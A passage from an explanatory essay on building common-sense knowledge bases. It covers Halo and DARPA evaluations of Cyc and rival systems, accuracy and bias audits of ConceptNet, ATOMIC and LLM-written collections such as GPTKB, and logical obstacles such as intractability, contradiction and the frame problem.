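Ontoprise's record also shows how much a knowledge base depends on the questions its builders have seen. Its engineers first encoded the textbook without looking at Vulcan's sample questions, and the result covered only about 30% of them. They revised it until it covered about 70%, but it scored 44% on the unseen exam. Some of that drop is due to harder exam questions, but some is surely due to fitting the knowledge base to the samples. A builder who tests a knowledge base only on the questions used to develop it will overestimate its coverage.

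Vulcan estimated each team's cost at about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for the 70 pages. SRI's team put in about 28 person-months, or more than eight working days per page. At $10,000 a page, the roughly $200 million spent on Cyc would have paid for 20,000 pages of textbook. Vulcan considered the cost far too high for a Digital Aristotle, and the next phase of the project tried to reduce it by giving scientists tools to enter the knowledge themselves.

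### Where the marks went

Before the exam, the teams drew up a taxonomy of the ways knowledge systems fail. Afterwards they tried to assign every lost mark to a category. Some categories were too coarse or too vague, but the teams still identified problems that all three systems had with modelling, explanation and speed.

Modelling failures came from knowledge that was wrong, missing or too narrow. Barker and colleagues report that their system's engineers had written that only positive ions can be Lewis acids (substances that accept a pair of electrons), which any chemist would have recognised as false. The engineers had also assumed that a question asking for an ionic equation was about chemicals in solution. This held for the questions they had seen, but the exam included one about a chemical heated to 300°C. The second mistake is more worrying because a chemist reviewing the rules might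 well have accepted it.

All three systems failed badly on a question about phenol, a very weak acid. It gives phenol's acid constant, Kₐ = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a very dilute solution, C = 1 × 10⁻⁵ moles per litre. The student has to work out the pH, decide whether the value is acceptable and, if it isn't, explain why. The usual shortcut for a weak acid gives

```
[H⁺] ≈ √(Kₐ × C) = √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸
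pH   = −log₁₀[H⁺] ≈ 7.4
```

A pH above 7 means that the solution is alkaline, but adding an acid to water cannot make it alkaline. The shortcut counts only the hydrogen ions that come from the phenol. Water supplies some of its own, about 10⁻⁷ moles per litre, and normally they are too few to matter. In this solution they outnumber the phenol's. Adding the water constant, K_w = 10⁻¹⁴, corrects the error:

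```
[H⁺] ≈ √(Kₐ × C + K_w) = √(1.13 × 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 1.06 × 10⁻⁷
pH   ≈ 6.97
```

The difficulty resembles the one with the rule about halving peanut butter. The pH shortcut works over a wide range, but the formula doesn't show where that range ends. A program could catch the absurd result with one more rule, that an acid's solution has a pH below 7. But explaining the result requires knowledge about the formula, including what it leaves out and when that matters. The textbook could rely on students to pick this up, whereas the teams would have had to encode it.

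The systems also lost marks for explanations that the professors found hard to follow. Cyc could put any step of its reasoning into English without further work by its engineers, but it had little ability to pick out the steps that mattered, and some of its explanations ran to more than 16 pages. One grader remarked that the calculations were correct "but once again buried". SRI got the best marks for explanation by writing English templates for its rules by hand. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the system ensured that a template matched its rule. A readable explanation could therefore be wrong about how the system had reached its answer.

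### What people did for the systems

None of the systems read the exam. For each question, a person who understood both English and chemistry wrote a formal version, and the system worked on that. One multiple-choice question is about mixing solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide and asks which of five statements is true. Simplified from the version in Barker and colleagues, SRI's encoding began like this:

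```
There is a reaction R.
R starts from:   nickel nitrate, sodium hydroxide
R produces:      P
Answer (a)  if P contains no precipitate
Answer (b)  if P contains sodium nitrate, and it is a precipitate
...
```

The system then reasoned as follows:

1. Both starting materials are ionic compounds, so this is a metathesis reaction, in which the compounds swap partners.
2. Swapping partners gives nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate.
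3. According to the textbook's table, nickel hydroxide does not dissolve in water.
4. An insoluble product of a reaction is a precipitate, so the answer is (d), that nickel hydroxide will precipitate.

The system did all the chemistry itself. But the question mentions only mixing, and a person had already decided that this meant a reaction and that the statements were claims about its products. According to statement (c), nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate will be produced, which matches the result of the system's second step. The system returned only (d), so the encoding presumably ruled out (c) somehow. A chemist might rule it out because sodium nitrate stays dissolved as separate ions.

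A committee checked that the translations were faithful. A translation failed if a student fluent in both languages could infer something from it that the English did not support. This rule stopped the teams from adding answers to the translations, and it sometimes lost them marks. On one question, none of the three systems could explain the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 in front of it. The subscript is the number of oxygen atoms in one molecule, and the 3 in front is the number of molecules. SRI's system had separate concepts for the two but no general method for comparing concepts. Barker and colleagues thought that a more elaborate query might have produced the answer, but it might also have broken the fidelity rule.

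The scores therefore show how well the systems could reason after experts had translated the questions for them. They would have done worse with ordinary users typing questions in English. Only Ontoprise tested how sensitive the answers were to the wording of the translation. It tried different encodings of two questions and got similar answers. Later in the project, *Capturing a Taxonomy of Failures During Automatic Interpretation of Questions* catalogued what goes wrong when a program interprets questions from untrained users. Language models can now do much of this translation, though they introduce errors of their own.

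Chemistry is also an unusual subject for testing common sense, because chemists have already written most of it down as laws. The exam's 25 free-form questions came closest to everyday knowledge. One asks why tap water conducts electricity well when pure water does not, which is easy for anyone who knows that tap water contains dissolved minerals. SRI's system scored 35% on these questions, its lowest mark for any part of the exam. Vulcan had expected Cycorp to benefit here from its thousands of general concepts, and was surprised when it did not. But these questions were also meant to go slightly beyond the syllabus, and many depend on chemical method, so they are a poor measure of any system's common sense.

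### DARPA's tests

DARPA's questions were closer to Cyc's purpose. Its High Performance Knowledge Bases programme, which ended in 1999, spent $34 million over three years on ways to build large knowledge bases quickly. The main test imitated the work of an intelligence analyst. In an invented crisis, Iran and Saudi Arabia fight, and Iran closes the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. The systems had to answer questions such as what risks Iran would run by closing the strait. A good answer would be that the closure breaks an international norm, so other countries might impose sanctions. Such answers require broad but fairly shallow knowledge of motives, threats and alliances.

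Two groups of contractors competed in June 1998. The group under Teknowledge used Cyc, while the group under SAIC, a defence contractor, used only Cyc's most general categories and combined them with knowledge bases from several other places. In each of seven batches of about 110 questions, Teknowledge's group answered more questions and got more of them right. The gap in accuracy on the questions each system answered was close to zero in the first three test batches, but widened to about ten percentage points after DARPA's examiners changed the scenario.

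This is Cyc's best showing in any of these tests, and its advantage in coverage makes sense, because that is where a large stock of general knowledge ought to help most. But the test compared only two groups, which differed in many ways, and one of them had a knowledge base 13 years in the making. The questions were also less new than Halo's, because the examiners generated them from templates that the contractors had in advance, like "What risks would [country] face in [action]?" The templates allowed for billions of questions, so nobody could store the answers, but the contractors knew every form a question could take. Knowing the forms also made it feasible for Teknowledge's system to translate the questions from English automatically.

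After each test the groups had four days to improve their systems before retaking it. Their scores rose, and they did about as well on a fresh batch of similar questions, so the repairs helped with more than the original questions. It is less clear whether such gains can continue as a knowledge base grows. In another DARPA test, systems had to work out how an enemy would get around a destroyed bridge or a blocked tunnel. George Mason University's team raised its coverage from under half of the problems to 80% within weeks, with almost no loss of accuracy. A team from the University of Southern California, which had attempted every problem, expected further growth to be harder, but the test was too short to show whether it was right. The team's reason was that the facts affect each other. For example, once a system knows about clearing mines, it has to reconsider how an army might ford a river.

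DARPA also wanted to know whether builders could save work by starting from existing knowledge. Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999) studied this in the programme's first year in *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?* and found that some kinds of prior knowledge help more than others. They measured the reuse rate as k/n, where n is the number of terms a new knowledge base needs and k is the number of those terms already in the old one.

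SRI, which belonged to SAIC's group, applied the measure to its own work over two years. It started from an ontology of about 3,000 general terms, derived mainly from Cyc. Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues (2000) report in *Ontology Construction Tool Kit* that this ontology supplied 16% of the terms SRI needed for the final knowledge base. The rate varied a lot by subject. The ontology already had all the terms SRI needed for reasoning about time and for paths such as pipelines. To encode the question "Has post-Shah Iran launched ballistic missiles in wartime?", the engineers could reuse the relations for who performs an action, with what device and after what event, but they had to add ballistic missiles as a new kind of weapon. The Halo figures are similar. Barker and colleagues estimate that 10% to 20% of SRI's chemistry knowledge base, including unit conversion, came from its existing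 library.

The reuse rate measures how much old material ended up in the new knowledge base, not how much time reuse saved. SRI had set out to test whether reuse makes the work faster, but it had no second team starting from scratch for comparison. Reuse also added work, because the engineers had to translate the ontology into another language, learn their way around it and extract the parts they needed. Their first selection kept 446 of its 16,434 axioms. When Stanford merged its knowledge bases with SRI's, the two groups found that they had represented one party's support for another in incompatible ways, and they held a meeting to settle it. SRI reused only terms and the basic structure that connects them. The ontology contained no if-then rules, so the study could not test whether Cyc's rules would have been useful to anyone else.

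People's habits also hindered reuse. Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues (2000) observe in *Using Prior Knowledge* that knowledge engineers prefer their own representations to other people's, even though the differences often don't improve the finished system. Programmers routinely reuse each other's software when it is well packaged and its purpose is clear, but nobody had yet packaged knowledge that way.

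## Audits of what ConceptNet and similar collections contain

Anyone can download ConceptNet, pick entries at random and ask people whether those entries are true, whereas outsiders could read only parts of Cyc. ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that asked web users to type in things everybody knows, such as "a car is used for driving". In 2004 Hugo Liu and Push Singh released the first ConceptNet, which stored these sentences as triples.

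Later versions of ConceptNet contained much more. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) lists sources including online games designed to collect common knowledge, the dictionaries Wiktionary and WordNet, facts from Wikipedia's information boxes, and the category hierarchy of OpenCyc. That version had over 21 million triples, each with a numerical weight for its strength, and 36 core relations such as IsA, PartOf and UsedFor.

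About 18 million of those triples came from Wiktionary, so most of ConceptNet is about words, such as the fact that the Czech for "cold" is *studený*. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, counted 3.4 million English triples in a later version and found that 90% of them dealt with categories or vocabulary, which leaves roughly 340,000 for the everyday knowledge ConceptNet is known for.

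### What one triple leaves out

Speer and colleagues use these three entries to show how ConceptNet links facts together:

```
(car, UsedFor, driving)
(driving, FormOf, drive)
(drive, HasPrerequisite, have license)
```

A program that follows the path from "car" can conclude that using a car requires a licence. That conclusion is usually right, but the last triple omits almost everything a careful person would add.

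A ConceptNet entry normally attaches to a word, whatever its meanings, so "lead" is a single item for both the metal and the verb. Speer and colleagues chose this deliberately. Ordinary text is ambiguous too, so a program can match its words to ConceptNet without first working out what they mean. Some entries specify a part of speech, but that would not separate driving a car from driving a nail or driving cattle.

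The triple also has no place for circumstances or exceptions. Many countries require a licence on public roads but not on private land, and learners drive without a full one. The triple doesn't give a quantity, so a program can't determine from it whether every driver needs a licence or each car needs only one. It doesn't distinguish legal requirements, such as having a licence, from physical ones, such as having a vehicle.

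The weight doesn't help with any of this, because a low weight could mean either that few sources support the triple or that it has many exceptions, and these should be treated differently. In Cyc, someone could have written the rule for all drivers, made it true by default and put it in a microtheory for traffic law.

A language model might correctly answer that a farmer needs no licence to drive a tractor across the farmer's own field. A program that checked this answer against a triple stating that driving requires a licence would mark it false. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers, describes ConceptNet's triples as "awkward, or insufficiently expressive" for general knowledge. It calls for any new resource to record the context in which each piece of knowledge applies.

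### How many entries people accept

Hwang and colleagues drew 3,000 triples each from ATOMIC, ATOMIC 2020, TransOMCS and the commonsense part of ConceptNet, and had three crowd workers judge each triple. ATOMIC consists of 880,000 triples that crowd workers wrote about what people do and why, for example that someone gets a car repaired to maintain it. The researchers expanded ATOMIC into ATOMIC 2020, which has 1.33 million triples, including new material on physical objects and a selection from ConceptNet. A program extracted the 18.5 million triples in TransOMCS from the grammar of sentences on the web.

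The judges accepted 91.3% of the sample from ATOMIC 2020, 88.6% from ConceptNet, 88.5% from ATOMIC and 41.7% from TransOMCS. The gap between TransOMCS and the rest is too large to be due to sampling, but the ranking of the other three is much less certain.

The standard was lenient, since a triple passed if a majority of its judges thought it true always, often, sometimes or probably. The licence triple would surely pass. This is a sensible way to judge common sense, but a program that treats accepted triples as general rules will make more mistakes than the acceptance rate suggests.

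The headline figures are also unweighted averages over relations. One relation in ATOMIC 2020 has 334 triples and another has 165,590, but both count equally towards the 91.3%. Weighting each relation's acceptance rate by its number of triples lowers the figure to about 88%. The largest relation, which covers what objects can be used for, scored only 82.3%, partly because the researchers had asked for creative uses as well as ordinary ones. A judge asked whether a use is likely may reject a creative one, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat, even though it is possible.

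West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) later audited 1,000 ATOMIC 2020 triples in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* and found 86.8% acceptable. Most of the difference from the original 91.3% comes from the choice of relations, because they studied only seven of the 23, and the original rates for those seven average about 88% when weighted by size.

Acceptance varies just as much within ConceptNet, from 96.3% for entries on what things are used for to 71.9% for entries on what is part of what. Someone grounding a model in ConceptNet should therefore check the rates for the relations they plan to use, because the average doesn't show that more than a quarter of the part-of entries are wrong.

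### Accuracy is not coverage

An accurate collection can still lack almost everything a user asks about. Hwang and colleagues assessed coverage by counting how many of one collection's triples also appear in another. ATOMIC 2020 contained just under half of the commonsense part of ConceptNet, which is unsurprising because they had copied much of that part into it. The original ATOMIC, which is mostly about social life, and ConceptNet, which is mostly about objects, shared less than 1% of their triples.

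TransOMCS shows that size alone is a poor guide to what a collection contains. At 41.7% accuracy, it should contain more than seven million acceptable triples, several times as many as any of the other collections. Yet it included less than 8% of ConceptNet's triples. Some of the shortfall comes from the method of comparison, which ignored small differences such as plurals and capital letters but counted a paraphrase as a different triple.

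None of these audits measures how well a collection covers users' questions, which is what matters for grounding. Two collections could overlap completely and both lack the answers a plumber needs. Measuring coverage would require a list of real questions.

Hwang and colleagues doubt that people will ever write enough triples to cover everyday situations, so they propose using the triples to train a model, COMET, that completes a triple from its beginning. Given "take a nap" and the relation Causes, it can produce "have energy". They tested it on 5,000 beginnings about events and objects that it had not seen in training, and judges accepted 84.5% of its endings. GPT-3, which is more than 400 times larger, got 73.0% with a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so this result doesn't show how COMET would compare with a current model.

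COMET generates a completion for anything a user can phrase, which in one sense solves the coverage problem. But its knowledge is stored in its parameters, so there is no entry to look up when a completion is wrong.

### Prejudice stored as common sense

Volunteers who contribute common knowledge also enter some people's beliefs about groups such as lawyers, Muslims or women. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) looked for such statements about 329 groups, defined by origin, religion, gender or profession. They collected more than 100,000 ConceptNet triples about these groups and about 30,000 sentences from GenericsKB, a collection of general statements gathered from the web. The ConceptNet triples included (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) and (church, UsedFor, brain washing).

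They turned each triple into a sentence, masked the name of the group, and ran two classifiers on it. One measured sentiment, and the other measured regard, meaning how well or badly a sentence portrays the people in it. In ConceptNet, the sentiment classifier marked 4.5% of the statements as favourable or unfavourable, and the regard classifier marked 3.4%. The figures for GenericsKB were 36.5% and 38.6%. These figures include flattering generalizations, such as that British people are brilliant, so the share of statements that are prejudiced in the usual sense is lower.

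The classifiers were also fairly inaccurate. When Mehrabi and colleagues compared them with human labels on ConceptNet triples, the regard classifier found 70% of the prejudiced triples, but only about a third of the triples it marked as prejudiced were. The sentiment classifier was right about half the time and missed nearly three quarters of the prejudiced triples. The totals are therefore rough estimates. The contrast between the two collections is more reliable, and so is the finding that some groups fare much worse than others. For one group, the regard classifier marked 17% of the ConceptNet statements as negative.

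An entry such as (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) is also ambiguous. It might record that lawyers are dishonest, that people say they are, or only that the two words often occur together. A person can guess which is meant, but a program that puts the entry in a model's prompt as a fact loses the distinction between what people believe and what is true, which Cyc's microtheories could preserve.

Models trained on the triples inherit the problem. Mehrabi and colleagues used a version of COMET trained on ConceptNet to generate 112,000 statements about the same groups, including (muslim, Causes, terrorism) and (mexican, Causes, poverty). On average, the regard classifier marked about 25% of the statements about religious groups as negative, a higher share than for any group in ConceptNet itself. However, COMET started from a general language model, so some of this may come from that model's earlier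 training.

Mehrabi and colleagues then removed every triple that either classifier had marked and retrained COMET. The share of its statements that human judges rated neutral rose only from 55.8% to 60.5%, while the share they rated valid fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. The filter removed favourable triples as well as unfavourable ones, and with classifiers this imprecise it must have discarded many harmless facts. Hwang and colleagues used a slower method for ATOMIC 2020, paying crowd workers to remove invalid and prejudiced entries from three of the relations they took from ConceptNet.

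### Collections that models write

In 2021 West and colleagues reversed the usual order of work. They had GPT-3 write the triples and people judge a sample:

1. They showed GPT-3 ten events from ATOMIC 2020, such as "X looks at flowers", and had it continue the list. Repeating this with different examples gave 165,000 events.
2. For each event and each of seven relations, GPT-3 wrote ten endings, for instance what X needed beforehand or how X felt afterwards. After removing duplicates, they had 6.5 million triples.
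3. Crowd workers judged 10,000 of these, and the researchers used most of the judgements to train a smaller model to recognise bad triples.
4. The smaller model, which they call a critic, scored the whole collection, and they discarded whatever fell below a chosen threshold.

One of the discarded triples listed wearing a shirt as a result of a man being unable to find his shirt. Before filtering, judges accepted 78.5% of a sample of 3,000 triples. The strictest threshold left 2.5 million triples and raised the acceptance rate to 96.4%. That rate is nearly ten points higher than the rate for human-written triples covering the same relations, and the filtered collection is four times as large as the human-written one.

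West and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's triples cost about $6,000 and that the 600,000 human-written ones cost at least $40,000. That works out to about a quarter of a cent for each GPT-3 triple that survived the strictest filter, not counting the cost of the critic, and nearly seven cents for each human-written triple. Assertions in Cyc cost dollars each, though they also took much more thought.

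The 96.4% figure measures only agreement with crowd workers, because the critic was trained on crowd workers' judgements and crowd workers then judged the triples it accepted. GPT-3's triples are also sometimes repetitive. For how a person reacts to an event, it generated over a million triples with only about 2,000 different endings, while people had written 62,000 triples with about 12,000. Across all seven relations combined, however, GPT-3's collection was more varied.

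GPTKB, a project led from Dresden, does the same for encyclopedic facts. It starts by prompting a model for triples about one arbitrary subject, the engineer Vannevar Bush. The model then identifies the people, places and things in those triples, and the program prompts it for triples about each one in turn. According to *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), the first run, with GPT-4o-mini, produced 101 million triples in 27 hours for $3,500. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues spent $14,000 on a similar run with GPT-4.1, described in *GPTKB v1.5* (2025).

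Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, sampled 100 triples from each step outward from the starting point, Vannevar Bush. Another language model compared each triple with snippets from a web search and judged 75% true and a further 5.5% plausible. Accuracy stayed about the same far from the starting point, where the subjects were more obscure. It was highest for places (75.7%) and lowest for sports (67.5%).

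They also checked triples by hand until they had found 50 that they could not verify. In 32 of these, the subject was real but the model had attached the wrong fact, usually something closely related. Nine had obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent subjects, and the other nine had relations that made no sense, probably because the program had merged relations that only looked alike.

Earlier editions identified everything by name, so the city of Munich and Steven Spielberg's film *Munich* became one item. The latest edition, described in Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, gives each item a number and a short description, and uses a model to check whether a new mention matches an existing item. For example, the collection had 365 members of the eurozone when the program identified items by name alone, and 30 when it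 used descriptions. The real number is 21.

GPTKB 2.0 contains 38.4 million triples from GPT-5.1 and cost $6,992. People judged 94.5% of 200 triples true and 2% false. The improvement over 75% is probably real, but the model, the method and the judges all changed at once, so it is impossible to say how much the descriptions contributed. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) gives some indication. When an automatic judge saw triples without the description of their subject, the share it marked true fell from 92.8% to 80%. Many of these triples were correct, but their wording alone did not show what they were about.

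Descriptions do not fix every weakness of triples. GPT-5.1 also produced (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km), which puts one of the two cities in the name of the relation. This is Lenat's old difficulty with relations among three things, and it helps explain why GPTKB 2.0 has 207,633 relations while ConceptNet has 36.

| Collection | Who wrote it | Triples | Estimated cost | Judged acceptable or true |
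|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet, commonsense part | Mostly volunteers | Roughly 340,000 | Not known | 88.6%, by people |
| ATOMIC 2020, seven relations | Crowd workers | 0.6 million | $40,000 | 86.8%, by people |
| GPT-3's triples, unfiltered | GPT-3 | 6.5 million | $6,000 | 78.5%, by people |
| GPT-3's triples, strictest filter | GPT-3 and a critic | 2.5 million | $6,000 plus the critic | 96.4%, by people |
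| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | $14,000 | 75%, by a model |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | $6,992 | 94.5%, by people |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. A judge can look up who directed a film, but whether someone who votes for a friend intends "to give support" is a matter of opinion, and the judges of commonsense triples only had to decide whether they were likely. Still, the table shows that a model can now write a collection as accurate as a human-written one for a small fraction of the cost.

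### Checking a model against itself

Checking a model's output against triples extracted from the same model can miss hallucinations, even if most of the triples are accurate, because both can contain the same error. GPTKB v1.5, for example, was extracted from GPT-4.1. Ghosh and colleagues found a triple in it that made William McKinley the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, which they correct to the 17th. If GPT-4.1 tells a user the same thing, a program that checks the answer against GPTKB v1.5 will find a matching triple and pass the error as verified.

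An unrelated reference work with errors in 5% of its entries would catch most of the model's mistakes, because it would rarely be wrong about the same fact in the same way. Errors in a collection drawn from the model come from the same weights as the errors in its answers, so they tend to fall on the same questions. GPTKB 2.0 could be 94.5% accurate and still miss most of GPT-5.1's hallucinations, because the wrong entries are concentrated where GPT-5.1 is wrong. A high accuracy rate is poor evidence that a collection can be used to check the model that wrote it.

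Such a check would still catch some errors, because models do not always give the same answer twice. GPTKB v1.5 often records that A is married to B without recording that B is married to A. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to supply the missing half for 100 marriages, it named the right person only 9% of the time. A program could flag disagreements like these for a person to review, but it could not determine which answer was right.

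Hu and colleagues describe GPTKB 2.0 as an approximation of what GPT-5.1 believes and say it should not serve as a gold standard. Its triples include no references to outside sources and will not be updated as the world changes. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced the method behind GPTKB, warns that the results depend on the wording of the prompt and show only a minimum of what a model knows.

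Such a collection is useful as a check only if someone adds evidence from outside the model. West and colleagues did this on a small scale with human judgements. A builder could also search for a document that supports each triple and drop the triples without one. The documents would then provide the grounding, and the triples would index them.

### Experts as reviewers

Some builders of symbolic systems think language models can remove the obstacle that held Cyc back, provided people review what the models write. Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) make this case in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, using a system with an ontology of about 9,000 concepts and a dictionary of 30,000 word senses, built by hand over three decades. They want experts to approve entries instead of writing them.

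In their trial, the system processed a short set of instructions for replacing a fuse on a ship. It stopped at six words missing from its dictionary, two words listed there only in other senses, and the phrase "power panel". Anthropic's Claude 4.5 then proposed an entry for each. The partial analysis of "Insert the fuse into the holder" had already established that a holder must be something one can insert things into. Claude looked up similar words, found that the dictionary classifies a receptacle as a container, and defined a holder as a container that serves to hold things. No existing concept fitted "power panel", so Claude created one under Device, with a purpose and a list of parts.

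This is a better use of hand-written knowledge than asking a model for facts at random, because the existing ontology limits what the model can propose and shows what is missing. But the trial produced only nine dictionary entries and two new concepts. All of them passed automatic validation, which checks that entries are consistent with the ontology, for instance that the parts of a device are physical objects. Claude carried out those checks too. Nirenburg and colleagues present the trial as a test of viability and did not measure accuracy at scale.

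One of the new entries shows why a person should still read them. The instructions are about replacing a fuse in a power panel, but the concept for the panel lists its parts as a door and circuit breakers. The ontology had no concept for a fuse, so Claude attached the word to the nearest available concept and added some constraints. The entry is valid because a circuit breaker is a physical object, but a breaker can be reset, whereas the instructions are for a blown fuse, which has to be replaced.

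Reviewing every triple in GPTKB 2.0 once, at 30 seconds each, would take about 160 person-years, slightly more than Lenat's team had allotted in 1985 for entering a desk encyclopedia by hand. A critic model like the one West and colleagues trained can use 10,000 human judgements to filter millions of triples, but nobody will have read most of the triples it keeps. Full review is realistic for a collection the size of a ship's maintenance manual, where an electrician could check every new entry in an afternoon.

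## Arguments about why adding facts did not end brittleness

Since the 1980s, logicians and critics of AI have argued that a larger knowledge base runs into problems besides missing facts, some of them mathematical. Researchers have since found causes of error in language models that more facts would not remove either. Models can now write millions of fairly accurate triples for a few thousand dollars, so builders could afford to cure brittleness if it came only from a shortage of facts.

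### Expressive languages are slow

Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, use a small database of university courses that lists two in computer science, csc248 and csc373. A program can find the number of computer science courses by counting rows. If someone then adds that csc148 or csc149 or both are computer science courses, and that csc373 is the only computer science course with an odd number, the answer becomes three, because csc149 is odd and so csc148 must be the extra course. To find this answer, the program has to consider the alternatives and rule one out, which it can't do by counting rows.

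Logic can express "one or the other", which a table of rows cannot. Levesque and Brachman argue that the power of a language determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". Much everyday knowledge is incomplete in this way. People know that the milk is in the fridge or on the table without knowing which, or that somebody must have a key without knowing who.

Each either-or fact can double the number of cases a program has to check, so 30 of them can produce about a billion cases, as Brachman and Levesque (2005) point out in lecture slides. In full first-order logic, the notation of the rule about halving peanut butter, no program can determine for every statement whether it follows from a knowledge base. Without variables and words like "every", a program can always get an answer eventually, but computer scientists strongly believe that any method will take impractically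 long on some inputs. These are worst cases, and a given program may do well on most questions. But nobody could describe an average question, so nobody could promise that a program would be fast enough.

A small change to a language can make it much slower. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, studied a simple language for describing categories, such as "a person each of whose children is a doctor". The program has to work out whether one description covers everything that fits another. In the basic language it can compare them piece by piece, and the time grows at most with the square of their length. Brachman and Levesque then added one operator, which narrows a relation, so that "child" can become "rich child". This allows descriptions like the following:

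```
a person each of whose children is rich,
and each of whose rich children is a surgeon
```

The two lines together imply that all of this person's children are doctors, but neither implies it alone, so the program has to combine them. In long descriptions, combining lines like these is as hard as general logical reasoning. Brachman and Levesque call this a "computational cliff". They also tried adding operators for descriptions like "a person with at least two grandchildren", which seem more likely to slow the comparison, but it stayed fast.

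A builder can impose a time limit, but then it is hard to specify which conclusions the program will reach. Levesque and Brachman give the example of a robot that must know whether it is raining before it can act. A program that checks a chatbot's answers while the user waits has the same time constraint. Cyc gave up completeness for this reason, and ConceptNet avoids the problem by storing almost nothing that requires case-by-case reasoning. Writing the knowledge in English doesn't help, because any language that can express as much as logic has the same difficulty. A language model that reads rules from its prompt can answer quickly only because its answer isn't guaranteed to follow from them.

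### What one contradiction does

A larger knowledge base is also more likely to contradict itself. Suppose a museum's knowledge base takes one entry from its website and another from an old leaflet:

```
1. The museum is open on Mondays.
2. The museum is not open on Mondays.
3. The museum is open on Mondays, or Oslo is in Spain.   (from 1)
4. Oslo is in Spain.                                     (from 2 and 3)
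```

Line 3 follows from line 1 because "A or B" is true whenever A is. Line 2 rules out the first half of line 3, which leaves the second. Any statement could replace the one about Oslo, so a checker that follows ordinary logic could verify any claim. The logic allows this derivation, though a real engine might never produce it.

Defaults avoid many such contradictions. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, write the familiar rule about birds like this:

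```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X).
ab(X)    :- penguin(X).
```

Here ":-" means "if", and "not ab(X)" means that the program cannot show that X is abnormal. Adding the fact that Pingu is a penguin therefore stops the first rule from applying to Pingu, without causing a contradiction.

Defaults make reasoning harder. In ordinary logic, adding facts never invalidates a conclusion, but with defaults a single new fact can overturn conclusions that the system has already stored and used. Before concluding that something flies, the program also has to check that no known exception applies. People seem to use defaults to save effort, but Levesque and Brachman noted that in the best formal accounts, reasoning with defaults is harder than reasoning without them.

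Defaults can also conflict. In a textbook example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both. Preferring the more specific rule, as Cyc does with penguins, doesn't resolve the conflict because neither rule is more specific. Someone has to add another rule or accept that the system has no answer.

Cyc's many specialised engines make such reasoning faster, but Tudor and colleagues object that running them takes processing power and that choosing among them takes more. They prefer a single reasoner with a few general mechanisms. They also warn that some popular solvers are unsuitable for large knowledge bases because they write out every instance of every rule before they start.

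Contexts such as Cyc's microtheories limit the damage by keeping the website's claims separate from the leaflet's. But a program can then use only what its current context holds or inherits. Separation can also hide a disagreement that needs settling, since the museum has only one set of opening hours.

### Carrying a cup of coffee

When someone carries a blue cup of coffee from the kitchen to a desk, the coffee moves with the cup, the cup stays blue, and the sofa stays where it was. A program can infer this only if its rules imply it. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes gave the name "frame problem" to the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts that might change, a separate rule for each pair would mean 100,000 rules, nearly all of them stating that a particular action doesn't change a particular fact.

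The obvious remedy is a default that things stay as they are unless something changes them. But suppose the cup is full and the keyboard beside it is dry. The person waits a minute and then jolts the desk, which wets the keyboard if the cup is full. Two histories fit the rules:

- The cup stays full during the wait, and the jolt wets the keyboard.
- The cup somehow empties during the wait, and the keyboard stays dry.

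Each history contains one exception to the default, so minimizing exceptions alone does not select the sensible one. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published this problem in 1986, using a loaded gun instead of a cup, and it is known as the Yale shooting problem. An appendix to a draft of McCarthy's essay *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) contains axioms by Vladimir Lifschitz that address the problem in terms of causes. Waiting does not cause a cup to empty, so the axioms rule out the second history. Raymond Reiter later showed how to replace the 100,000 rules with roughly one per fact, each listing everything that can change that fact.

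These solutions work if the designer can list all the causes. The qualification problem is that nobody can list everything that might stop an action from having its usual effect. The cup will reach the desk unless the handle breaks, a colleague takes it, or the person carrying it puts it down on the stairs when the phone rings. Defaults let a program ignore such possibilities until it receives information that one has occurred. But a person who sees drips on the floor suspects a cracked cup, while the program can infer a crack only if its rules connect drips with cracks.

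Adding an exception by hand prevents one failure but leaves an unlimited number of others. Lenat's best answer was to derive exceptions from general knowledge, as in the 1985 example of patients who lie to their doctors. That could work in principle, but only if the general knowledge has few gaps and the inference engine can find the right chain of reasoning in time.

### Whether common sense is a set of sentences

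McDermott had tried for years to express common sense in logic. His 1987 paper "A Critique of Pure Reason" attacked the view that most reasoning is deduction and that logic is the right theory of thinking, as Doyle (1987) sums it up in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*. Reichgelt (1987) names McDermott himself among the adherents of that view.

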